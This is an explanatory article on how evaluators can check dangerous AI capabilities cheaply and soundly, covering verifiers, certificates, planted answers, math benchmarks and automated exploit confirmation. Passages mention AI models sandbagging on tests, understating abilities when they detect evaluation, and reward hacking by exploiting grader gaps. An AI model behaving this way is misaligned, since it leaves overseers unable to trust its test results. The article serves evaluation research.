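# Which dangerous AI capabilities can be checked cheaply and reliably

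## What does it mean to check a solution cheaply and soundly?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would make serious harm more likely. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, usually before a company releases a model, and the results inform decisions about which safeguards the model needs.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm, so an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous one. Each evaluation is therefore based on a threat model, a description of who might cause what harm and how. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind lists the threat models her company tracks: autonomy, cyberattack, biological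 threats (one model for amateurs, another for experts), and machine learning research, where an AI that can replace a researcher lets a careless actor go ahead alone. The company intends its evaluations to trigger some time before a capability becomes exploitable, and it has committed to putting safeguards in place when an evaluation triggers.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Roughly, this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go past each successive capability threshold. Applying this rule would require tests that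 can show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

Six domains matter here. Cyber offence is finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AI research and development is building better AI, which an AI system might speed up or take over. Autonomous replication is a system setting up a working copy of itself on other machines and keeping it running without human help. Persuasion is changing people's opinions or actions through dialogue. Strategic deception is a system misleading the people who train or oversee it, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Weapons design is using AI to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to solve the problems that hold up their development. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, applies a framework with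 headings that correspond to all six, although its tests under AI research are for misbehaviour rather than research skill.

In any domain, someone or something has to decide whether an attempt worked. An expert who can do the task can usually recognise a good answer. But according to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. If no expert can supply the answer, the evaluator needs another way to tell a real success from a false one.

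### Verifiers

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a claimed solution. It can be a program, a measurement, an experiment or a panel of people. Security papers often call it an oracle.

A verifier is sound if it almost never accepts a false solution, even one designed to fool it. It is complete if it almost never rejects a true solution. Either property is easy to get without the other, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but such a verifier is useless.

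A verifier is cheap if checking one attempt takes far less money, time and expert labour than producing a solution. The standard is relative, so a week-long laboratory check is cheap if the solution takes a team five years to produce. That check would still be impractical if a model produced ten thousand candidates overnight, so the number of checks matters as well as the resources each one takes.

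A combination lock has all three properties. To test a proposed combination, you dial it and pull. A properly made lock opens for the right combination and no other. The pull takes a second, while searching for the combination might take days.

### The task and the harm

A verifier that perfectly judges whether a model has solved a task may still not show whether the model is dangerous. That also depends on how well the task represents the harm, which improving the verifier doesn't change.

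Verifiers often fail to check what a task requires. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps. It found flaws in the outcome validity of seven, meaning that a positive result did not reliably indicate success. SWE-bench Verified, for example, counts an agent's repair of a real software problem as correct if it passes a set of tests, but the tests miss edge cases. Earlier work cited in the paper found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. KernelBench, which grades code by running it on automatically generated inputs, overstated the rate of correct solutions by 31 percentage points because the inputs did not cover enough cases.

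In another example from the same paper, the flaw is in the task. The benchmark τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should recognise this and refuse, but an agent that returns nothing also passes, because it leaves the ticket unchanged. This do-nothing agent succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks without applying any ticketing rules, while an agent that runs on GPT-4o succeeds on 35%. Zhu and colleagues say that such a test lacks task validity, because an agent can succeed without the capability the test is meant to measure.

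Even a test with a correct grader and a well-made task may be weak evidence about the world outside it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) separates internal validity, which is whether the score reflects the capability, from external validity, which is whether the capability carries over to real settings. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) states that benchmark results for cyber offence are evidence of capability but do not estimate how probable a real autonomous attack is.

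Checking is difficult partly because evaluators cannot test some harms directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a direct test of some dangerous capabilities might require prompting a model to do dangerous work, such as parts of weapons development. Evaluators instead use a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the harm. The right proxy depends on the threat model. Liu and colleagues use short hacking puzzles to assess uplift, which is how much better a person performs with an AI system's help than without it. They argue that a test of an AI that attacks alone has to cover a whole attack, from reconnaissance to the final objective.

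Two biology studies suggest how much performance on a proxy can differ from the ability to cause harm. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage task. The studies differ in more than the grading, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of the gap. But even if every written protocol was graded correctly, the first study tested only whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could carry it out.

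As a remedy, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes mapping tasks by similarity and then checking that performance on a proxy predicts performance on nearby tasks. This would be better than choosing proxies by intuition, but nobody can run the check on the dangerous task itself.

### Why checking is often cheaper than solving

The generation-verification asymmetry is the difference in effort between finding a solution and checking it. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as a clear example in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes.

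Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and following another person's data-processing script can take as long as writing one's own. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. A writer can fill an essay with claims faster than a reader can check them. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

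Wei's most useful observation for test builders may be that people can make checking easier relative to solving by doing work in advance. A competition problem in mathematics is trivial to grade with an answer key. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a good set of test cases lets a machine check any number of programs. The preparation is done once, and each later check takes almost no effort. But an answer key normally comes from someone who could solve the problem, so this is harder to do for tests that no human can solve.

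Wei then asks what makes a task easy for AI systems to learn, and names five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

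Fast, scalable checks let a verifier handle many solutions with little time and compute. Low noise resembles soundness and completeness together, but it is weaker than soundness because a verifier can judge nearly all ordinary attempts correctly and still have one gap that a determined cheat can use every time.

Wei derives "verifier's law" from these properties. Wei claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The mechanism is reasonable enough. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well among a model's attempts, so quick and accurate scoring allows many training steps with a strong signal in each. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the good ones. It suits problems like finding the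 smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons.

However, "law" is too strong a word, and this is better read as a conjecture. It says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, but nobody has defined a unit of verifiability. The essay's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and we can't infer much about how AI would have done on them. The condition "possible to solve" also makes the law hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved problem was not possible to solve, or not yet. Wei presents the sharper prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, as a belief.

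If the conjecture is even roughly right, the dangerous capabilities that evaluators can test most cheaply are also the ones that training improves fastest. According to CSIS, cyber threats have arrived before others partly because code is easy to validate and developers train their models heavily on it. A domain without a good verifier might be advancing more slowly, or it might only look slow because nobody can measure it, and the conjecture does not help distinguish the two.

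### Why it is not always cheaper

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking is easier than solving because of the problems they happen to look at. Computer scientists who say this usually have in mind the class NP, which is roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Almost everyone believes that checking is often easier than solving for these problems, but they were selected for being easy to check.

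His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish. Generating such a program is easy, but verifying whether an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do it for every program.

One commenter under the post compares asking for a program that halts to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the customer can send it back and ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone who wants a halting program can refuse any program that does not obviously halt. This works well as long as the supplier is honest. A commenter on Wentworth's side points out that an adversary will search for cases that look fine and are not, and that the verifier has to be right on whatever the adversary picks. This commenter adds that reviewing a paper seems easier than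 writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

An answer can also be easier to check if the solver has to supply something more with it. The newsletter Computer Things points out that this works even for a claim that a program halts. If the claim is that it halts within N steps, a checker can run it for N steps and see whether it stops. The number N is then a certificate, an object that proves a claim when someone checks it. A commenter gives another example. Someone who is given only the product of two large primes has to solve a very hard factoring problem to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If they are given the primes as well, they only need to confirm that each is prime and multiply them, which is quick.

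Wentworth's objection succeeds against the general slogan, but not against the claim that matters to a test builder, which is about particular tasks with particular certificates. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) similarly argues that when AI systems check each other's statements, catching some false claims takes as much expertise as producing the right answer, and that checking works best with outside help such as tools, evidence or formal proofs.

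### One hole, or no holes at all

Security shows most clearly where certificates exist. Write B(p, x) for "program p does something forbidden when it runs on input x". Two claims about p look like mirror images:

- p has a hole: there exists an x such that B(p, x).
- p has no hole: for every x, not B(p, x).

The claim that p has a hole is existential, so one input x that exposes the hole proves it. That input is the certificate, and a checker can verify it by running p on x, without knowing how x was found or being able to find it. No single run can prove that p has no hole, because that claim is universal and covers every possible input. A program that reads just 32 bytes has 2^256 possible inputs, about 10^77, which is too many to try.

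Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can decide every case of any non-trivial question about what programs do. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of it for methods that analyse and verify programs without running them. People can still prove particular programs safe, and the proof then serves as a certificate, but somebody has to write it, and it covers only the properties its author managed to state.

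In the thread under Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, one argument is that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. A commenter on the other side accepts that verifying arbitrary software is harder, but replies that a correct claim of a security problem is usually easy to confirm. Even if nobody else can follow Alice's explanation of the problem, she can settle the argument by attacking the system. This is the reply to Wentworth that matters for offence, because an attacker needs only one hole, and so does an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can attack. Another commenter objects that it helps the defender much less, since finding and fixing holes, for however long, never establishes that none are left.

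Universal claims also arise outside security. One commenter gives the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden message. Even if the plan has no hidden message, showing it to someone does not prove this.

One confirmed success proves that a model can do a task. Proving that it cannot is harder, because that claim covers every prompt, every set of tools and every number of tries, and the model may not be trying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities. A sound verifier makes a pass believable, but it cannot turn a failure into proof of inability.

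### What a small error rate does

How much error "almost never" allows in the definition of soundness depends on the number of attempts, and AI systems can make a great many.

Suppose a model makes 1,000,000 attempts at a hard task and 100 of them are valid. A verifier that accepts 95% of valid attempts and only 0.1% of invalid ones would accept 95 valid attempts and about 1,000 invalid ones. Fewer than 9% of the attempts it accepts would be valid.

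In general, let v be the share of attempts that are valid, c the rate at which the verifier accepts valid attempts and f the rate at which it accepts invalid ones. Then:

share of accepted claims that are real = vc / (vc + (1 − v)f)

When v is tiny, the share of accepted claims that are real depends mostly on f. In the example, raising c to 100% increases that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting f to one in 100,000 increases it to about 90%. An evaluator could instead send every accepted claim to an expert, but at an hour per claim, finding the 95 real results would take about 27 working weeks, and this assumes the expert can tell which results are real.

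Making a check sounder can also make it more expensive, especially where valid solutions are rare. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep the ones that pass a check and train on them, argues that reducing false positives takes more checking effort near the frontier of discovery. If checking costs much more than generating candidates, the budget for checks limits the pace of discovery.

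Now take a model that cannot do the task at all. It submits wrong answers to a verifier with the same 0.1% false-accept rate, and the evaluator marks the task as solved if any answer passes. With k independent tries the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − f)^k. For 1,000 tries:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If a verifier accepts one in 1,000 wrong solutions, a model that gets 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of being credited with an ability it lacks. At 100 tries the chance is about 10%, and at 5,000 it is over 99%. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 tries, the verifier would need a false-accept rate of about one in 100,000.

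*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies this effect in systems that keep sampling answers until one passes an imperfect check. Each extra sample raises the risk of returning a false positive. When a false positive does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the best number of samples for almost every model in the study is zero.

The 63% figure holds only if the tries are independent, and real tries seldom are. If a model keeps submitting the same wrong answer to a fixed program, the program rejects it each time, which lowers the risk. But a model that finds a gap in the verifier can use it repeatedly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. A verifier's average error rate on ordinary wrong answers is of little use in predicting it. One experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*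 (2026) compared two verifiers. The one with the lower false-accept rate at the start of training produced the worse model, apparently because its errors all lay on one side of the right answer and training pushed the model in that direction.

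## How can a test be graded when no human can solve it?

A test with an answer key can only contain problems that somebody has already solved, so it can be no harder than its author can manage. A mathematics project called First Proof comes close to that limit. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they had solved but never published, so every problem had a solution that no model had read. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each, and they would have to repeat this work for every new system. A system that got full marks would have matched the contributors, but the test could not show how far it surpassed them.

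Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use the name "post-comprehension regime" for the situation in which current benchmarking methods can no longer measure significant improvement in the best models. At least one of four conditions then holds:

1. People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier.
2. Nobody has a trustworthy answer, because people cannot practically verify one even if a model proposes it.
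3. People cannot judge a whole answer.
4. Difficulty labels lose their meaning, because people cannot tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

There are five ways to grade a test that no human can solve. The evaluator can ask for a certificate that proves the answer is correct, plant a known answer in the task, withhold a measurement to check the answer against, hold a contest (or use an open-ended score), or search the answer for errors.

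### Certificates for unsolved problems

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. For a long time nobody could produce one with 668 rows. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill such a grid, too many to try them all. But a finished grid serves as its own certificate, because checking it takes only about 150 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and the company's model Claude.

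FrontierMath: Open Problems is an Epoch AI benchmark of problems that no human has solved. In July 2026 it had 50 problems, each with its own checking program. Some of these programs can't confirm everything the mathematician wanted to establish. For example, if a problem asks for a construction that works for every positive integer, no program can check them all. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a substitute in which the model submits an algorithm and the program runs it on integers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but it isn't a proof. The programs can also miss correct solutions. Epoch AI dropped two problems in July 2026 because their programs would have done so too often.

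HorizonMath, which first appeared in March 2026, automatically checks answers to 113 problems. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of check. If a problem asks for an object that nobody has found, a program tests whether the candidate has every required property. If it asks for an improvement on a known object, the program tests the candidate and compares its score with the published record. If it asks for an exact formula for a number, the program calculates the formula's value and compares it with a reference value. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 problems. Seven were among ten that people had already solved, which are included for calibration. The other six solutions were new, and experts in the relevant fields verified them.

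Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, though, so the solver has no object to submit. The proof itself can be the certificate if the solver writes it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom built the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős on this principle, and Epoch announced it on 1 September 2026. It has 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for the number of problems he posed. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open. A model has to prove each conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task.

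A program called Comparator grades the submissions. Its designers assumed that the submitter is trying to cheat. Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture using no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, then replays the whole proof through Lean's core checker. The evaluator still has to trust the core checker, Comparator and the sandbox around it, and to trust that each Lean statement matches what Erdős meant. Google DeepMind's library supplied 50 of the statements, and Epoch used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain.

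Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, disproving one for $218 and proving another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In the same run, Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra showed that no fixed fraction works. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because it cost $405. The attempt could exceed the $300 budget only because they had metered Astra at another model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's own.

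Lean makes the check very sound but less complete, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof in ordinary prose. According to Epoch AI, a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

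On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. Many of the proofs, but not all, came with a certificate in the form of a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) put the total at 372 problems, only 127 of them with machine-checkable code. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reported that three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn, all from the group without Lean proofs. Three is not many, but mathematicians may need years to work through the rest.

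### Planted answers

An evaluator can also start from an answer and build the problem around it. For example, the evaluator could list 10,000 people and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they are friends. The evaluator then picks 1,000 people at random, makes them all friends with one another, and asks a model to find a group of 1,000 mutual friends. A solution certainly exists, because the evaluator put it there. To grade an answer, the evaluator only has to check that each pair in the submitted group are friends, and doesn't need to know how to find such a group.

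But planting a group can leave a trace. An ordinary person on this list has about 5,000 friends, usually within 100 either way. A member of the planted group has about 5,500, because they are friends with the 999 other members and about half of the 9,000 people outside the group. A model can therefore find the group by sorting the list by number of friends and taking the top 1,000, without doing the search the test was meant to measure.

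A planted group of 50 would be better hidden. Each member would have only about 25 more friends than average, which is well within ordinary variation. But some other statistic might still reveal the group. The evaluator has to anticipate every statistic that planting changes, and a model that is better than the evaluator at this kind of problem may find one the evaluator missed. The answer also has to be stored somewhere, and a careless evaluator might leave it in a file the model can open.

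Planting a known answer in a test works only where the answer is easier to hide than to find. Test writers can't plant a proof of an open conjecture, for example, because they would need to have the proof first.

### Measurements the model has not seen

Sometimes an instrument can supply the answer. An evaluator can ask an AI to predict the height of a river in ten days' time, wait, and read the gauge, even if no hydrologist could make the same forecast. Biologists have run a similar contest, CASP, since 1994. Entrants predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

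Forecasts can't be graded more precisely than the outcome is measured. A gauge accurate to a centimetre cannot distinguish a forecast that is off by one millimetre from one that is off by three. The data also have to stay secret, and they lose their value as a test once they enter a later model's training data.

HorizonMath does something similar for its formula problems, but hides calculated digits instead of measurements. The prompt gives at most five significant figures of the target number, while the verifier normally requires a match to 20 decimal digits. The extra digits matter because a model can try many formulas. About one unrelated number in 100,000 would match five digits by luck, so a million guesses would produce about ten matches at five digits, but almost certainly none at 20.

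One of the problems concerns an integral with a value of about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed this formula, in which Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions:

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

It agrees with the reference value to 140 digits.

However, the prompt also contains the integral, so a model can submit code that matches the reference by calculating the hidden digits numerically, without discovering anything. Wang and colleagues forbid this, and they use a language model to screen answers for numerical integration, copied decimals and other banned operations. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 8 problems within the rules, but another 43 of its answers passed the numerical check and failed the screen. With the numerical check alone, it would have appeared to solve 51. The reliability of the grading therefore depends on the language model's judgement, and Wang and colleagues accept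 that it may sometimes miss a loophole or reject a legitimate answer.

### Contests and open-ended scores

Two chess players can find out who is stronger by playing each other, even if no spectator understands their moves, because the rules determine who wins. An evaluator can compare a model with the best humans the same way if the task has clear rules for winning.

If a model beats the world's best player in 100 games out of 100, an evaluator can conclude that the model is far stronger than the human, but not how much stronger. A model with a true win rate of 97% would get this result about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), while a model with a win rate of 99.99% would get it almost every time. Games against humans no longer help to compare such models, but matches between the models can still rank them.

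The other option is a score with no fixed maximum, such as the size of an improvement on a published record. One HorizonMath problem asks for seven rows of six whole numbers, each row starting at zero and increasing. Every pair of numbers within a row must have a different difference from every other such pair in the seven rows. The goal is to make the largest number as small as possible. The published record is 112, so 111 passes. But even a model vastly better than any mathematician could improve the record by at most seven, because the rows produce 105 differences, and 105 different positive whole numbers cannot all be smaller than 105.

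GPT-5.4 Pro beat two published baselines in HorizonMath, but how impressive that is depends on how much work went into those baselines. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the organisation counts a problem that asks for a new record as solved after the first improvement, because it chooses records that people have made significant efforts to break, and a new record will usually have received less attention.

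### Searching for an error

Suppose a 50-page proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can check this with one multiplication and know that the proof fails without understanding the rest of it.

Marro and colleagues call the counterexample a witness, meaning something that proves an error and can be checked against a short excerpt of the answer. A failing test case or an internal contradiction would also count. A domain is witness-admitting if its wrong answers have witnesses. Much of mathematics and programming qualifies, but subjective judgements and claims that something exists, made without a construction, do not.

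They turn this into a benchmark that works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. The other models attack both, and the question survives only if nobody shows that it is badly posed or that its author's answer fails.
2. Each of the other models answers the question.
3. The question's author either accepts an answer or submits a critique with a witness.
4. The author and the answerer can debate the critique. A panel of the remaining models then votes on it, and people decide whenever the panel is not unanimous.

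An answer that no valid critique defeats is "critique-resilient". To turn the results into a ranking, Marro and colleagues estimate a strength β for each model and a difficulty θ for each question:

probability that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − θ))

When strength (β) equals difficulty (θ), the answer has a 50% chance of surviving. When β is two units higher than θ, the chance is about 88%. The pattern of wins and losses determines θ, so nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard.

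They ran the procedure on eight models and 352 mathematics questions, producing 2,464 answers. The human judges, who had master's degrees or doctorates, spent about 90 hours on disputed critiques. The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with scores on three human-written competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. It barely changed when GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, replaced the human judges. This suggests that a judge can settle disputes between much stronger competitors, but it is still indirect evidence about the superhuman case, since qualified people could follow most of these disputes.

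An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, because a better critic might find an error in it. In the study, GPT-5.4 classified 160 of 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question, or about 4%, as contradictory. At least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong, so the critics had missed errors.

The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure misses fewer errors as models improve. That may be right, but this comparison cannot detect a mistake that both models make, because the models then agree. Shared mistakes are a particular worry if the models learned from similar data.

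The procedure can also reject a correct answer. A critic may object that an answer skips too many steps for anyone to check it, and the answerer loses if the judges agree. If a model is above expert level, this could penalise it for the answers humans are least able to understand.

### What a failure means

If the check is sound, a pass on an unsolved problem is strong evidence of ability, because the model had no known solution to copy. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the problem may have no solution that the verifier could accept. Epoch AI estimates, from what it calls very rough guesses, that this is true of at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems. The object that a problem asks for may not exist, which these verifiers cannot confirm, or it may be too large to check. If between 60 and 90 problems in a set of 100 are solvable,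 a model that solved 60 might have solved all the solvable ones or only two thirds of them.

FrontierMath Erdős removes most of this problem by accepting disproofs, although a conjecture might still turn out to be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms. Failures remain ambiguous for other reasons. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts outside the official run, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five conjectures in total:

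| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

An evaluator who tried conjecture 548 only once would have had a two-in-three chance of recording a failure, if those three attempts are representative. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Most of the remaining conjectures got between two and five attempts each, all unsuccessful. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. So at least 12 conjectures that every attempt reported by Adamczewski and Bloom had failed to solve were solved less than two months later.

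It also helps to know which problems a model failed. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems to get its 372 solutions, but Hindustan Times reports that the company has not released data on which ones the agents failed to solve. Outsiders cannot tell whether the failures cluster in harder problems, in certain fields or in problems with no solution. With a fixed list like the Erdős set, they can at least see every failure.

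Unsolved problems are also hard to sort by difficulty. Test builders often measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, but there is no such measurement for a problem nobody has solved. Epoch AI asked its contributors to guess how long the best-suited mathematician would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of success. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks for some problems to 3–10 years for others. Epoch reports that the mathematicians generally warned that these guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise".

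A problem's age is no better as a measure. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. A problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody tried it, or stay listed as open after someone has solved it. Bloom's website changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine notes that people had solved some of them years earlier.

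Planted answers avoid both difficulties. Every problem has a solution, and the evaluator can adjust the difficulty, for example by shrinking the hidden group of friends. Evaluators can also time people on small versions to estimate, at least roughly, how hard the larger ones are. If the model fails, it 
did not find an existing answer with the time and tools it had. A pass is more doubtful, because the model may have found a trace of the planting instead of solving the problem. Before using a planted problem, an evaluator can run simple statistical programs on it. If sorting people by number of friends finds the group, the problem is not above expert level.

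## Why can a machine confirm a software exploit?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an exploit is an input or a small program that uses it. A working exploit proves that the flaw exists, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as working. A program that freezes or prints nonsense may have given an attacker control, or it may just have an ordinary bug.

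To check automatically whether an exploit works, evaluators mainly use a detector for illegal memory access, a comparison between a flawed program and its repaired version, or a secret that only a working exploit can retrieve.

### Detecting illegal memory access

Most operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. If a C program sets aside 10 bytes for a name and then writes a 13th, nothing in the language stops it, and the extra byte can overwrite other data stored nearby. Attackers can use errors like this to crash a program and sometimes to take it over.

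AddressSanitizer, a tool that Google researchers presented in 2012, catches many of these errors as they happen:

1. The evaluator compiles a special build of the program, with an extra check before reads and writes.
2. As the program runs, AddressSanitizer keeps a map of the bytes it may use. The map has forbidden gaps around each object, and memory becomes forbidden once the program has released it.
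3. The evaluator runs this build on the submitted input.
4. If the program touches a forbidden byte, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the type of error and its place in the code. The evaluator then accepts the submission.

The report shows that this build made an illegal memory access on this input. A model can't get the same result by convincingly describing a bug that doesn't exist. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of one of its own models, claims that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". It supports this with an earlier test, in which Anthropic sent the Firefox project 112 bugs found by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real. That is a very good record, but it doesn't prove that the tools are perfect. If 2.6% of such reports were false, 112 real ones in a row would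 still happen about 5% of the time.

AddressSanitizer misses some errors. If the program writes to byte 5,000 of its 10-byte name, the write may jump over the forbidden gap and land in another object that the program is allowed to use. The tool then reports nothing. It also reports nothing when a login page accepts the wrong password, because the program has made no illegal memory access.

AddressSanitizer can also correctly report a bug that no attacker could use. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test program that feeds in the input may need privileges that an attacker lacks, or the system's other defences may block the attack. Some errors, such as reading a single byte too many, are hard to exploit on their own. AddressSanitizer is therefore a very sound check for memory errors but a much less sound check for attacks.

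The detector can also check only the inputs it gets. Anthropic describes a flaw that automated tests hit five million times without catching. Each run took little compute to check, but none used an input that would have exposed the flaw.

### Comparing a flawed program with its repaired version

If a task is to reproduce a particular bug, a crash alone isn't enough, because another bug may have caused it. Differential execution deals with this by running the same input on builds from before and after the developers fixed the bug. The verifier accepts the input only if the vulnerable build fails and the fixed build does not.

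The check needs no human judgement, so it works on a large scale. The CyberGym benchmark covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. For each one, an AI agent gets a description of the flaw and the project's code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best score in the original CyberGym study was 20%. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that by April 2026, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Claude Mythos Preview, the model in Anthropic's study, had scored 83.1%.

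A pass shows that some difference between the two builds prevents the failure, but that difference may not be the intended fix. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from CyberGym and related collections, and the median source-code fix changed 1,003 lines. If those changes also removed a second bug, an input that triggered the second bug would crash only the older build and pass the comparison. *CYBERBINGYM* reduces this risk by also requiring the type of memory error expected from the target bug, though two bugs can still produce the same type of error.

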